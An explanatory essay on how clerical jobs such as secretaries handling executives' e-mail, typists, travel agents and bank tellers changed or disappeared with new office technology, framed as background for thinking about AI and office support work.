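# How specialist clerical jobs such as e-mail secretaries disappeared, and what that suggests about AI and office support work

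## Office support work before the personal computer

Office support workers free other people to do different jobs, for example by typing a manager's letters, keeping the manager's diary, filing copies and answering the telephone. During the twentieth century, office support grew into one of the largest kinds of paid employment in rich countries, and women held most of the jobs. In the United States, office and administrative support peaked at 12.7 percent of all workers in 1980, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay by the economist David Deming in Forked Lightning. The share has fallen by nearly half since then.

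Much of that decline happened because personal computers let managers type, file and send messages themselves. The general question is what happens to a support job when its task becomes easy for everyone, and people now ask it about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly language models. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, write and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that also carries out tasks with software, such as booking a room or sending the message it has drafted.

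The answer depends a good deal on whether the question is about tasks, jobs or occupations. A task is a single piece of work, such as typing one invoice or taking one telephone message. A job is the set of tasks that one person does. A sales manager's secretary in 1955 might type, keep his diary, meet his visitors and arrange the flowers, and together those tasks made up her job. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, and somebody has to decide which jobs belong in it, because no two employers combine tasks in quite the same way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1969) explained that it wrote standard job descriptions so that its field staff could put workers with different payroll titles into one occupation and compare their pay.

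A principal is the manager or professional whom a support worker serves. In *The office secretary*, a British thesis, almost as many secretaries worked for middle managers as for senior and executive managers. Some clerks had no principal. A typist who filled in insurance policies all day, for example, got her work from outside customers. She worked in a back office, an office whose main output is clerical processing.

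A new machine usually changes tasks within a job. Whether the job disappears depends on its other tasks, and whether the occupation shrinks also depends on how much of the work people want once it is cheaper.

### How an office produced one letter

In a mid-century office, a manager, who was nearly always a man, dictated his letters to a stenographer or secretary, who took them down in shorthand. Shorthand replaces ordinary spelling with quick signs for sounds. According to Forked Lightning, a writer of Gregg shorthand, the best-known system, could exceed 100 words a minute, compared with about 30 in longhand.

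Stenographers added their own shortcuts to shorthand, so whoever took the dictation generally had to type it too. *The shorthand-typist*, a web page by former typists about British offices in the 1950s, reports that nobody but the writer could read the notes. Davies (1982), in *Woman's Place Is at the Typewriter*, describes the same problem among American stenographers decades earlier.

A typist needed to know how many copies to make before she started a letter. To make a carbon copy, she put a sheet of carbon paper between the top sheet and a thinner sheet behind it, and the keys printed through. If the manager asked for another copy after the letter was done, she had to type it again. *How to Be a Dictator*, a 1960 booklet from the dictating machine company Stenocord, gives the example of a businessman who thanks a customer for an order and asks for an original and three carbons, for the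 shipping department, the salesman who handles the account and his own file. One office manager of about 1920, quoted by Davies, estimated that stacking the sheets took each typist up to a minute per letter, and he gave the job to an office boy.

The typist then put the finished letters in a hard-covered book, with a leaf between each, and the book went to the manager for checking and signature. A former secretary interviewed about the 1970s in Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* remembered such a book going back and forth. If the manager spotted a wrong character, he marked it in soft pencil, and the typist covered it with white fluid or a strip of coated paper and typed over it, usually a little out of line. A change of mind often meant retyping the whole page. In legal work a single mistake meant a new page, according to a recollection held by the Old Treasury Building,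 an Australian museum, from a woman whose sister trained as a legal secretary in the early 1970s.

Once the manager had signed a letter, an office boy or girl might run the envelope through the sealing machine and take the internal copies round. The last carbon went to a file clerk. A badly filed letter was practically lost. Davies describes a mail-order firm that received about 60,000 pieces of correspondence a year and sorted them into twenty alphabetical divisions of about 3,000 papers each. In the busy season, two or three clerks spent much of their time hunting for letters. After the firm moved to vertical files with 200 divisions, a clerk had about 200 papers to look through, and the firm estimated that the change saved $1,000 a year in labour.

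Before the Whyte-Hook Paper Company of Toronto bought a dictation system, its manager's twenty letters a day took 150 minutes of his time and 350 minutes of his secretary's, or 7.5 and 17.5 minutes per letter. These timings for dictation and typing appeared in a Canadian trade journal in 1956 and are reproduced in *Men, Women and Machines*, Dewalt's (2000) history of the dictating machine. Because the journal was reporting on the firm's new system, the old method may look slower than it was, but two other figures are close. A Vancouver insurance company put shorthand dictation at seven minutes. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tools for Old Tasks* (1989) estimated that a 1960s secretary needed about twenty minutes for a letter with a couple of drafts. If the Toronto figures are roughly right, one manager's outgoing mail took nearly six hours of a secretary's day.

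### Who did which part

In small offices one person might do all the support work. Larger offices divided it into separate jobs, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1955) defined. A stenographer's main duty was to take dictation from one or more people and type it up. A typist worked from material others had written. Class A typists handled rough drafts, technical vocabulary, foreign languages and complicated tables, while Class B typists copied clean drafts and filled in forms. Class A file clerks decided where documents belonged and kept the system in order, while Class B file clerks put away papers that had already been classified. Switchboard operators connected incoming, outgoing and internal calls and sometimes took messages. Some also worked as receptionists, and typing at the switchboard could take up most of their day.

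Many large organisations put their typists in one room, called a typing pool, where they worked for anyone in the building. Sue Beer, who joined one at a construction company in London's Leicester Square, recalls in *The shorthand-typist* that the typists sat in rows as if at school, with a manager at the front who handed out the jobs and set the exact minute when each of them could go to the lavatory. The word-processing centres of the 1970s were a later version of the typing pool.

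The pool was meant to save on wages. From the early twentieth century, office managers who admired Frederick Taylor's time studies in factories held that each task should go to the lowest-paid person able to do it. A stenographer should not do what a typist could do, and an executive should not even sharpen a pencil if a lower-paid worker was free. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey from June 1969 illustrates the differences in pay. In Lawrence and Haverhill, an area on the border of Massachusetts and New Hampshire, a Class B typist averaged $81 a week, a Class A typist $90, a general stenographer $96.50 and a secretary $119, nearly 50% more than the Class B typist.

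These managers tended to treat typing as the whole job. Davies describes a recording of one stenographer's typewriter over a four-hour morning, published in the business magazine *System* in 1913. The machine ran steadily for only about eighty minutes. The stenographer spent most of the remaining time opening and sorting mail and taking dictation, and by noon she had finished everything she had been given. A manager interested only in typing would have seen a machine idle for two thirds of the morning, but her department head might well have been satisfied with her work.

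The private secretary's job was the least like work in the pool. Private secretaries, who early on were often men, worked for one principal or a very few and had to use judgment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1955 definition covers making appointments, receiving visitors, handling calls and confidential mail, taking dictation, and writing routine letters on her own initiative. A 1924 survey, which Davies discusses, found that the median secretary had about 130 duties. Of those who answered, 84 percent composed letters themselves, 62 percent made appointments and 42 percent looked after flowers. The 130 is a rough figure, since the surveyors counted folding a letter and putting it in the envelope as two duties, but the work was varied. According to *Time*'s *A Letter from the Publisher* (1954), a secretary at one of the magazine's bureaus ran the Teletype machine, corrected her chief's spelling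 and took dictation that could reach 35,000 words for one cover story.

The secretary also controlled access to the principal. Her desk was often next to his door, and she decided which visitors and calls reached him. One manual that Davies cites claimed that good handling of callers saved an executive one to three hours a day. The manual's writer had an interest in making secretarial work look valuable, but even one hour a day is a lot of managerial time, and a count of pages typed would not include it.

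Dictating machines show how easy it was to overlook much of this work. A manager could record his letters at any hour, and a typist could transcribe them without ever meeting him. The savings looked large. The Toronto firm reported that its new system cut the time spent on its daily twenty letters to 36 minutes for the manager and 150 for the secretary. Yet for decades suppliers in Canada complained that they had reached only 20 to 40 percent of their market, and an American marketing study concluded that two thirds of installed machines were no longer in use. One Montreal secretary told a trade journal in 1976 that she would quit if her employer bought a machine. Dewalt argues that the makers had misunderstood the work. A stenographer in the room queried a meaning, supplied a word or let the manager see from her face that a sentence had gone wrong.

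That explanation is persuasive, but it rests on a handful of interviews, and some secretaries in the same article preferred the machine, provided the boss was articulate. Two other explanations fit the sales figures. Equipment dealers blamed executives who liked the prestige of a private secretary. A marketing manager at Philips admitted in 1979 that handwritten drafts were by far the most popular way of preparing a letter for the typist, which suggests that many managers could not compose aloud.

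### Why the typewriter created clerical jobs

American offices before the Civil War had four basic clerical jobs: copyist, bookkeeper, messenger and clerk. The copyist wrote out documents by hand. The number of people who wrote for a living grew after the typewriter arrived, although a machine faster than a pen might have been expected to reduce it. Typists and secretaries went from under 0.5 percent of American jobs in 1900 to 3 percent in 1950, according to Forked Lightning. The 1900 figure must be partly a reconstruction, because the census grouped all office workers together as clerks and copyists before 1910, but the increase is undisputed.

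The essay gives two reasons why the typewriter created office work. Every machine needed an operator, and typing made accurate written records cheap, so businesses wanted many more of them. Subscribers to Dun, Barlow and Co., a credit-rating firm and an early customer, used to have to visit one of its offices and read a handwritten ledger. The firm bought typewriters for its head office and forty more for its branches, sent them out with carbon paper and instructions, and began to mail reports to subscribers, which created typing work that had not existed before. According to *American office in 1900*, from the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a German computer museum, carbon paper let a typist produce a letter and its file copies in one operation. This also created work inside the firm, because someone had to file the copies.

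The hours of typing an office needs are the number of pages multiplied by the time each page takes. If a copyist writes 30 words a minute and a typist manages 60, each page takes half as long, and the office needs fewer people only if it produces less than twice as many pages. American offices came to produce far more than twice as many.

Davies would give the machine less credit. On her account, large corporations came first, with their departments, distant customers and need for records, and the typewriter followed. The timing supports her. William Burt had a working machine in 1829 but could find no one in Detroit or New York to finance it, though it was also slower than handwriting, which probably made financing harder to find. Christopher Sholes was by one count the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. The gunmaker Remington agreed to manufacture his design in 1873, but its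 agents had sold only 400 machines by the end of 1874. The boom came in the 1880s, as offices grew. All the factories together made 15,000 machines in 1886, and two years later Remington alone was making more than 1,500 a month.

Demand for paperwork probably existed before the typewriter, which made it much cheaper to meet. Later inventions seem to have had a similar effect. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) describes rapid growth in clerical and administrative work between 1940 and 1970. It cites research linking patents to occupations, which found that between 1940 and 1980, inventions affecting office clerks tended to add to their work, while those affecting factory workers tended to replace them.

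This growth depended on principals not operating the machines themselves. One reason they didn't was lack of skill. Mark Twain bought an early typewriter after watching a saleswoman type 57 words in a minute, but at home he only got up to twelve. At that speed, a 150-word letter takes twelve and a half minutes to type. The Toronto manager spent seven and a half minutes dictating one, so a slow typist saved time by using a secretary, even without considering their salaries. The other reason was status. British managers of the 1950s were not expected to know how to type, according to *The shorthand-typist*, and would have thought it beneath them.

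## When secretaries handled other people's e-mail

E-mail came into companies while many managers still relied on someone else to type. A message could arrive in seconds but then wait on a secretary's computer until she printed it. Marc Andreessen, an investor who co-founded the web browser company Netscape, described the routine to the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in *Marc Andreessen* (2026). The secretary took the printout to the executive, who wrote a reply by hand. She then typed the reply at her desk and sent it, often to another secretary.

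Andreessen named no company or year, and he was making a point about AI, which can now do parts of a secretary's work (Fortune, 2026). He thinks jobs outlast the tasks in them. Accounts from the period are better evidence, and they support his description of the routine, although it varied considerably from office to office.

### Printing, filing and replying

Managers at technology companies did this too. Grudin writes in *Managerial Use and Emerging Norms*, a Microsoft Research paper, that in the late 1980s a high-tech manager might have his e-mail printed and filed, then read it just before his next scheduled meeting with the sender. The secretary handled e-mail like paper memos, and a message could go unread for days.

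Robert Wallace, a president of the oil company Phillips 66, did not want e-mail, because he didn't type. He accepted it only because the system also handled scheduling, and at first he dictated his replies to his secretary. He later began typing them himself with two fingers, because that let him deal with people whenever it suited him. Mary Boone, a management consultant who interviewed him for a book, tells the story in *Computers And The CEO* (Eisenhart, 1991).

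Other managers could type but handed their mail to secretaries because there was too much of it. For *Diversity in the Use of Electronic Mail* (1988), Mackay interviewed 23 heavy users at a corporate research laboratory that had used e-mail for more than a decade. One was a manager she calls Ann, whose staff copied her in on many messages. Ann marked messages for her secretary with one of five flags: file this, take some action, reply, for your information, or remind me. The secretary could then handle them without asking what Ann wanted. Ann refused to spend more than half an hour a day on mail, and delegating a message was worthwhile only if it took her less time than handling it herself.

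For some secretaries, e-mail was one more feature of the word processor. Ruth Murphy, who had worked for the state of Massachusetts for 26 years, told The Christian Science Monitor in 1989 that she liked her word processor mainly because her boss, a lawyer, always wanted changes once he saw a document in print. She said she could also use it to send mail within the department and to other offices.

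Secretaries to senior people were still handling their bosses' e-mail in 2005, and the work had become quite elaborate. For *Working Together Inside an Emailbox*, Muller and Gruen (2005) interviewed sixteen assistants to high-level managers and executives at a large technology corporation. All had access to the boss's main e-mail account. Eight said the boss received more than 100 messages a day, and nearly all of them checked the account constantly.

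The software was designed for one user per mailbox, so the assistants devised workarounds. Some bosses put messages in a folder called "Print", and the assistant printed them and moved them to "Done". Four assistants typed notes into incoming messages. A long invitation, for example, might reach the boss with a line at the top saying that these people wanted a talk, that it fell in the week of the Denver trip, and that the assistant had already declined. Five assistants held a daily "Mail Session" with the boss, by telephone if the boss was travelling. Three kept paper folders numbered 1 to 31 for the days of the month, and each evening took out whatever the boss would need the next day.

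When managers asked assistants to print a document, they also expected them to staple or bind it and leave it somewhere the manager would be sure to see it, such as on the desk. Muller and Gruen at first found the repeated requests odd because managers could have printed the documents themselves.

### Whether anyone was an "e-mail secretary"

In the records, handling e-mail appears only as a duty within a secretary's job, not as the separate, short-lived occupation that the phrase "e-mail secretary" suggests. All the secretaries described above had other work, usually including the calendar, the telephone and travel.

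Lists of job titles also suggest that e-mail secretary was never a common occupation. *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*, an entry in the American occupational database O*NET OnLine, gives ten sample titles, none of which mentions e-mail. It lists operating e-mail systems as a task, alongside others such as greeting visitors and getting the copier repaired. When a professional association asked 3,200 office workers for their titles, the results in Peoria Magazines included administrative assistants (30 percent), executive assistants (18 percent) and secretaries (5 percent), but no e-mail title. These lists can't rule out such a job, because O*NET covers present-day jobs and 27 percent of the association's members fell under "other", but an occupation of any size would probably have left some trace.

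Muller and Gruen found two people who came close to being e-mail specialists. One worked for a company whose website invited the public to write to certain executives by name. The executives read none of these messages. This one clerical worker read them all, and sent résumés to the personnel department and product ideas to technical staff. She had no training for this, and she and her supervisor had apparently made up the job as they went along. Neither of them tracked whether anybody replied. The other was one of three assistants to the same manager, and handled his telephone and calendar as well as his e-mail, while a second went with him to meetings and a third dealt with the managers under him. So when managers took over their own e-mail, a task disappeared rather than an occupation.

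### Why managers started typing

Grudin recalls that for most of the forty years organisations had used software, the refrain was "Managers don't type", but this changed quickly. He cites a report that the share of chief executives using computers rose from 21 percent in 1989 to 76 percent in 2002, and a September 2001 government survey in which over 80 percent of executives and managers used computers, mainly for e-mail and the Internet.

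"Using a computer" can mean very little, though. When Boone started her book, she had a list of 100 chief executives who supposedly used computers. She rang them and found that many never switched the machine on, or used it only to check the occasional share price. The 2001 survey has a similar problem. A summary table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which groups managers with professionals, shows that 80 percent used a computer at work but only 66 percent used the Internet or e-mail. So even in 2001, a third of the group did not handle e-mail at work. Their computer use was still well above the 53.5 percent that the Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) reports for all workers.

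Grudin's explanation is that almost everything changed at once. E-mail attachments, the Web and PowerPoint arrived in the 1990s. Faxes, couriers and cheap long-distance calls had sped up business. Software became easier to learn, and people practised at home. Older managers retired, and their replacements had used computers as students or in junior jobs. The keyboard lost its association with secretaries as professionals bought personal computers. Companies also cut secretarial support, which forced managers to do more for themselves.

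Grudin was writing for software designers and does not say how much each of these mattered. Attachments probably explain why managers came to want e-mail. In the 1980s they had reasons to dislike it: it spread rumours, let staff bypass them, and made it harder to put their own slant on orders from above, because staff could compare their version with the original. In the early 1990s some analysts still expected companies to get rid of e-mail once someone had proved that it hurt productivity. Attachments made e-mail a way to send formal documents, which managers needed. But a secretary could print an attachment as easily as a message, so attachments don't explain why managers began handling e-mail themselves.

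Generational change explains more. Computer Associates, a software company, ran retreats where executives learned to type, use a mouse and send e-mail. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Top Execs Slowly Becoming Computer Savvy* (1998) describes the typical participant as a man in his fifties or sixties who had never learned to type because he had never expected to need it. Attendance rose from 75 in 1993 to 108 in 1997, a tiny number next to all the executives in the country, so retirement must have removed far more non-typists than retraining did. Most chief executive posts probably changed hands over the thirteen years in which use by chief executives rose from 21 to 76 percent. Boone thought curiosity mattered more than age, but she was judging from sixteen chief executives whom she had chosen because they used computers.

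### Did the typing or the cuts come first?

Grudin's last cause is that companies cut secretaries first, and managers then typed their own e-mail because nobody else was left to do it.

The dates support Grudin, at least for the early cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Memo Pads Give Way to Modems* (1994) reported that the number of American secretaries, stenographers and typists had fallen by nearly 13 percent in a decade, to about 3.4 million, while the workforce grew by 14 percent. E-mail can have caused hardly any of that decline, because as late as August 2000 only 26.1 percent of workers aged 25 and over used the Internet or e-mail at work, according to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Thirteen months later the share was 41.7 percent. The article attributed many of the lost jobs to a deep recession and to personal computers, which let bosses write their own letters.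 A manager who lost his secretary around 1991 would have had to start typing letters, and so would have been ready for e-mail when it came.

Some evidence also suggests that having a secretary put people off learning to use computers. A former president of the University of Maine at Fort Kent, who retired in 1991, said in Harvard Magazine's *Why Can't Computers Age With Us?* (2002) that she'd had a first-rate secretary and so had never needed to learn the technology. She took her first computer class after she retired. Grudin saw something similar when a company introduced software for online meetings. Executives had staff to take the training course and set up their meetings. Middle managers wanted to use the software but would not make time for the course, and they pestered the support team for private lessons.

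Cuts can't be the only explanation, however. Robert Daggett, a San Francisco lawyer, was 63 when the Los Angeles Times interviewed him in 1994. By his own account, he used to be one of the men who said "I think and talk and she types". He had taken to computers about two years earlier, and now read his e-mail and wrote affidavits at the office and at both his homes. His secretary, Johanna Cancro, kept her job. Daggett still gave her his documents to tidy up and expected two cups of coffee a day, but the firm had also sent her on a management course, and she felt she was becoming more of an administrator.

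Cuts to secretarial staff are least convincing as an explanation for chief executives' use of computers, because chief executives were the least likely to lose a secretary. Scott Bradner, a columnist for Network World Fusion, wrote in 2000 that corporate executives now rarely had one. That looks like an exaggeration, given that Muller and Gruen's company had enough senior assistants in 2005 to support a council of them. If most chief executives kept their secretaries and three quarters of chief executives used computers anyway, something other than cuts must have persuaded them. I don't have data on what it was, but one executive, Wallace, said his reason was being able to answer people in his own time.

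For lower-level managers, the two causes probably reinforced each other. Once a manager could type, the company could more easily go without replacing a secretary who left, and the next manager then had to type from the start.

### The secretary who opposed meeting invitations

Grudin's best evidence about what secretaries did with e-mail comes from the aircraft maker Boeing. He interviewed twenty employees there and watched them at work over six months in 1997 and 1998, when the company was replacing seven incompatible calendar programs with a single one from Microsoft. The new program could send meeting invitations by e-mail, and the person invited could click a button to add the meeting to his or her calendar.

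One administrative assistant loved this, because it saved her typing in the details. The executive secretary who supervised her told Grudin in confidence that she was trying to stop people using the feature. When the executive received a meeting proposal by e-mail, he or she used to ask the secretary to schedule it, and she could point out the risks of agreeing. Now the executive sometimes just clicked to accept. The secretary found out afterwards and might have to cancel, which is more awkward than declining in the first place. The two women were in conflict, and Grudin thought neither quite understood why.

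The reason was whom they worked for. About 90 percent of Boeing employees left their calendars open for colleagues to read, and most managers' meetings were routine. Executives kept their calendars closed and did not show when they were free, since who was meeting whom could be sensitive. An executive secretary therefore needed to know which meetings would cause trouble. She gave her advice when the executive asked her to do clerical work, and when software took over that work, the executive stopped asking.

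This is one secretary at one company, but Grudin's other observations at Boeing are consistent with her account. Executives there were given video telephones because they liked the idea of seeing each other when they talked, but the equipment went unused. Their secretaries arranged the calls, finding a moment when both executives were free and bringing them onto the line, and there was no time to set up a second connection by computer. When the company considered making staff retype their calendars into the new system, the executive secretaries protested that a job of a few minutes for most employees would take them days.

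Grudin also quotes a former executive who had gone back to being an ordinary employee. As an executive he had found the calendar's automatic reminders a nuisance, because his secretary could tell whether he was getting ready in time. Without her, he had missed two meetings in the past week. He missed one of them because he lost track of the time while sitting at his desk, even though the meeting was in his calendar.

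By the 1990s some assistants were doing more than giving advice. The Las Vegas Sun reported in 1996 that secretaries who had once protected the boss from intruders might now deal with the problem themselves and tell the boss later.

### Executives who went on dictating

Some executives kept dictating their e-mails long after they needed to. In *Different strokes*, the British academic Sally Feldman (2010) describes a young man who had just become chief executive of a charity and dictated his e-mails to his secretary to type and send. She thought this pointless, since answering an e-mail oneself is much faster, and presumed he did it to show his status.

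She had only met the man, and he may simply have preferred to compose aloud. But her own career gave her reason to be suspicious. When she joined the BBC in the 1980s and asked for a typewriter, her horrified colleagues explained that the secretaries did the typing. She knew women producers who would never admit they could type, for fear of demotion. She thought the computer changed this because it was fast and complicated, and men were proud of mastering it as they had never been of typing. The Los Angeles Times had made the same point in 1994, writing that keyboard skill now carried a certain cachet.

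Before long it was embarrassing not to type. Bradner wrote in 2000 that a candidate for chief executive who typed badly would have a hard time explaining why in the interview. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Executives hiring computer tutors* (2003) describes a tutor, Jennifer Shaheen, who secretly taught executives skills such as opening e-mail attachments. Some insisted that she call only their mobile phones, in case a message left with a secretary started gossip. It is hard to know how common this was because, according to CIO's *Technically Challenged*, the many press stories about Shaheen's clients followed a press release from Shaheen, who was selling the lessons. Still, the embarrassment seems to have been real. At one of the Computer Associates retreats, an executive waited outside the room and admitted to considering not going in, for fear of being one of the stupidest people in the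 class.

IndustryWeek's *E-Mail And The CEO* (2004) shows how much executives differed in whether they let anyone else handle their e-mail. Judging by the jobs it mentions, the article seems to describe the years around 2000. Thomas Sullivan, who ran the coatings manufacturer RPM, had got his first office computer within the past year. When he travelled, his secretary checked his e-mail every day and told him about anything urgent. Michael Dell, of the computer company, received about 200 messages a day, read all of them, and let nobody else into his account. Neal Rabin, who ran a small software firm, thought it wrong for anyone to screen his mail.

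Michael Mack, who ran a restaurant chain, told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that a chief executive who spent an inordinate amount of time on the computer was probably not doing the job. Mack could use a computer himself, and did his banking on one. His argument is more respectable than the claim that typing is beneath a manager, but it still leaves somebody else to answer the mail. It also suggests why senior people could keep their secretaries when there was little left to type. If a company provides a secretary partly as a mark of rank, or to keep the boss away from the inbox, teaching the boss to type does not remove the reason for employing one.

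## Four ways a support job can end

A support job can end in four ways. In absorption, the people it supports take over its tasks, usually with a new tool, and the job shrinks or ends. For example, managers began answering their own e-mail instead of leaving it to their secretaries. In mechanisation, a machine does the task instead of a person. In relocation, another paid worker does the task somewhere else, such as in a typing pool, a contractor's office or another country. In renaming, similar work continues under a different title.

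Employment figures don't show which of the four has happened, because any of them can reduce the number of people classed as secretaries. A better test is to take one task from the old job and find out who does it now and whether anyone records the hours it takes.

| Outcome | Who does the task afterwards | Does anyone count the hours? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The person served | Usually not | A manager types her own letters |
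| Mechanisation | Nobody, apart from whoever looks after the machine | Few hours remain to count | A machine retypes a corrected page |
| Relocation | A paid worker somewhere else | Yes, in another budget | A typing pool types the manager's letters |
| Renaming | The same worker or a similar one | Yes, under another heading | A secretary becomes an administrative assistant |

The hours matter because absorption and mechanisation look alike in a company's accounts. When a firm lets a secretary go, her salary disappears from the books whether a machine or her former boss now does her filing. If the boss does it, he spends part of his working day on filing but his pay stays the same, so the accounts don't show the cost. This uncounted support work is called shadow work.

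Pure examples are hard to find, but updating manuals is close to a case of pure mechanisation. Manthorpe writes that when NASA changed a page in the typewriter era, somebody had to find every copy in the building and swap the old page for the new one. An organisation that keeps one shared file has no other copies to correct, so the swapping did not pass to the engineers.

Some work also just stops. Secretaries used to take down meetings word for word in shorthand. By 1996 the British Institute for Employment Studies, which Manthorpe quotes, was reporting with some surprise that a few bullet points, often written by managers, now counted as a sufficient record of some meetings. Managers had taken over a small part of the task, and nobody did the rest. Recently, word-for-word records have come back through automatic transcription.

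### Typists and the word-processing centre

Typing looks like the clearest case of absorption, although it first moved from secretaries to other typists, around 1970. Most office workers now type for themselves. According to Manthorpe, about 45,000 Americans still work mainly as typists or word processors, down from 250,000 around 2000.

"Word processing" at that time meant a way of organising people. IBM, which sold typewriters and dictating machines, encouraged companies to take typing away from individual secretaries and give it to specialists in one room with expensive equipment. Executives dictated to this centre, in some systems by telephone. The trade magazine *Administrative Management* compared the change to what Henry Ford's assembly line had done for car making. Promoters of these centres repeated arguments that office managers had made for dictating machines half a century earlier.

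Walter Kleinschrod, the magazine's editor, thought ordinary secretaries typed badly because they typed so little. He quoted findings that a secretary might spend only 2 percent of her time taking dictation and 19 percent typing and proofreading. He expected a well-supervised centre to speed up the work by 500 to 1,000 percent.

By his own figures, ten such secretaries spend about two people's worth of time on dictation and typing. Even if the centre did that work in no time, the firm could cut only two of the ten posts. The other eight secretaries would still be needed for the telephone, the mail and visitors, unless they had time to spare. Kleinschrod believed they did, and complained that a secretary spent much of her day waiting for something to do. That may have been true of some, but while they waited they were also available to answer the telephone.

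Companies moved typing to a central room, not straight to the managers, because the machines were expensive. IBM's Magnetic Tape Selectric Typewriter, introduced in 1964, recorded each keystroke on tape. An operator corrected a mistake by backspacing and typing over it, then put in a clean sheet, and the machine typed the corrected page at about 175 words a minute. In 1972 the tape version sold for $7,875, and an operator needed several months to become fully productive on it. A rival machine that could show a whole page on a screen cost $18,000 in 1977. Few companies could justify buying one for each secretary, let alone for each manager.

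The typing of first drafts moved to another typist, which is relocation. At the same time, the word processor did the retyping that had taken up so much of a secretary's day, and no other worker took it over. Law firms gained most because their long documents reused standard paragraphs, which an operator could call up from storage instead of retyping. By 1982 more than two thirds of law firms had word-processing systems.

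Many people involved disliked the centres. In 1972 an operator from Evanston, Illinois, who signed as D.W., wrote to a computing magazine that she had the lowest salary in her office and that her colleagues saw the operators as "part of the machines rather than as human beings like themselves". Two thirds of the word-processing staff there had left within a year. She also predicted, correctly, that people would ask for endless rewrites. One consultant described an organisation that removed every typewriter from its floors over a weekend to make everyone use the centre. By 1975 an IBM vice president was admitting that the company had pushed the idea onto firms it might not suit.

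The centres survived this criticism as long as the equipment was expensive. In the 1980s personal computers became good and cheap enough to replace the special machines, and typing moved out of the centres, first to departmental secretaries and then increasingly to managers and professionals. The change could be sudden. The former secretary whom Manthorpe interviewed went on maternity leave in 1982 and returned to find that the bosses had started doing their own typing, "seemingly overnight". Her employer leased computers to other businesses, so it was probably ahead of most.

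Once managers typed their own pages, hardly anyone timed the work any more. Kleinschrod had wanted centres to set a standard time for each typing task, as factories did for assembly work. A company that took his advice would have known fairly exactly what a page cost.

### Travel agents

Some support workers, such as travel agents, serve the public rather than a manager, so the person who might take over their work is the customer. In a Financial Times column summarised by AI Directory, Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford professor who studies automation, argues that people should worry less about whether a machine can do a job and more about whether the customer can do without it.

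The number of American travel agents fell by nearly 50 percent between 2000 and 2012, according to *Travel agents are back in business* (2026), an item on the website of the radio station Fuego 102.9. The internet plainly caused a lot of this decline, though not all of it, because the same years included the September 2001 attacks and two recessions. A traveller who books a flight online compares the times, types in the passengers' names and checks the dates, all of which an agent used to do. The website searches the fares and issues the ticket. The customer now does part of the agent's work, and software does the rest.

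The trips travel agents still arrange are mostly complicated. ASTA, the trade body for American travel agencies, says that agencies sell 70 percent of cruises and 60 percent of tour packages, but a little over 25 percent of all travel. ASTA wants agencies to look important, but the contrast is believable. Booking a flight takes minutes, while someone planning a first cruise may need hours to learn what an agent already knows, and a mistake could spoil the holiday.

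The number of travel agents left depends on who is counted. *Travel Agents*, an Arizona State University career page, lists about 71,000 jobs, while ASTA counts more than 310,000 people as "travel advisors". Part of the gap probably comes from the many self-employed agents, some of whom may sell only a few trips a year. The Fuego item, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that the number of travel agents on LinkedIn rose 63 percent between 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics nevertheless expects little or no change in employment from 2025 to 2035. Both could be right if many of the newcomers on LinkedIn sell travel as a side business. The new title doesn't settle who counts as an agent, because an advisor who books cruises is doing an agent's work.

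Inside companies, secretaries used to arrange their bosses' trips, often through an agency. Manthorpe points out that office workers now tend to book their own flights and hotels and file their own receipts. Customers book holidays in their own time, whereas the employer pays for the time spent booking a business trip, though probably without recording it as travel booking.

### Clerks under new titles

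Manthorpe also argues that much administrative work never went away, and that many administrators now work in human resources, business operations or compliance, which checks whether a company is following the rules. Clerical workers of all kinds made up roughly 18 percent of American workers in 1984, while secretaries and administrative assistants made up about 1.1 percent in 2023. He warns against treating the difference as a collapse, partly because the 1984 figure covers many more jobs than secretaries.

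Some jobs were certainly renamed. In the professional association's survey of job titles, administrative and executive assistants far outnumbered secretaries. Promoters of word processing also wanted new names. Typists in the centres became word-processing operators, and the secretaries left outside were to be called "administrative support" specialists.

The case is weaker for human resources and compliance, because Manthorpe gives no figures that follow tasks from the old titles to the new ones. Asking who does the task gives a mixed answer. A human resources assistant who updates a personnel database today does much the same job as a clerk who filed personnel records in 1975, but a compliance officer who works out what a new regulation requires does something no filing clerk did. These departments probably contain both kinds of work, and a count of their staff would not separate the two.

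A rough calculation suggests that renaming can't explain most of the decline. Office and administrative support employed 12.7 percent of workers in 1980 and has since lost nearly half of that share. If renaming explained the whole loss, around 6 percent of all workers would now be doing clerical jobs under titles that don't sound clerical. That seems far too many for human resources and compliance departments to hold.

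Renaming is easier to see where one job shrank while a related one grew. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that when companies installed automated telephone systems, they employed fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists, who took over the part of the operator's work that involved dealing with people. Even this was only partly renaming, because machines now connected the calls.

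### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are a harder case. For years economists used them to show that a machine can take over a job's main task without destroying the job. The cash machine arrived in American banks in the 1970s and took over withdrawals and deposits, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) points out that the country no longer has more tellers than when the machine was invented, although J. D. Vance, the US vice president, said it does when he used the story in an interview about AI.

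The economist James Bessen gave two reasons why bank teller jobs lasted after ATMs arrived. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Second, tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services.

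Bessen's two figures together imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 percent between 1988 and 2004. Thirteen tellers per branch is 65 percent of twenty, and 1.43 times as many branches with that smaller staff would employ 93 percent of the original number. Branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep the number level. The national total did rise over the longer period, but more slowly than employment as a whole. It is therefore fairer to say that new branches roughly made up for the jobs lost to the machines than that the machines created jobs.

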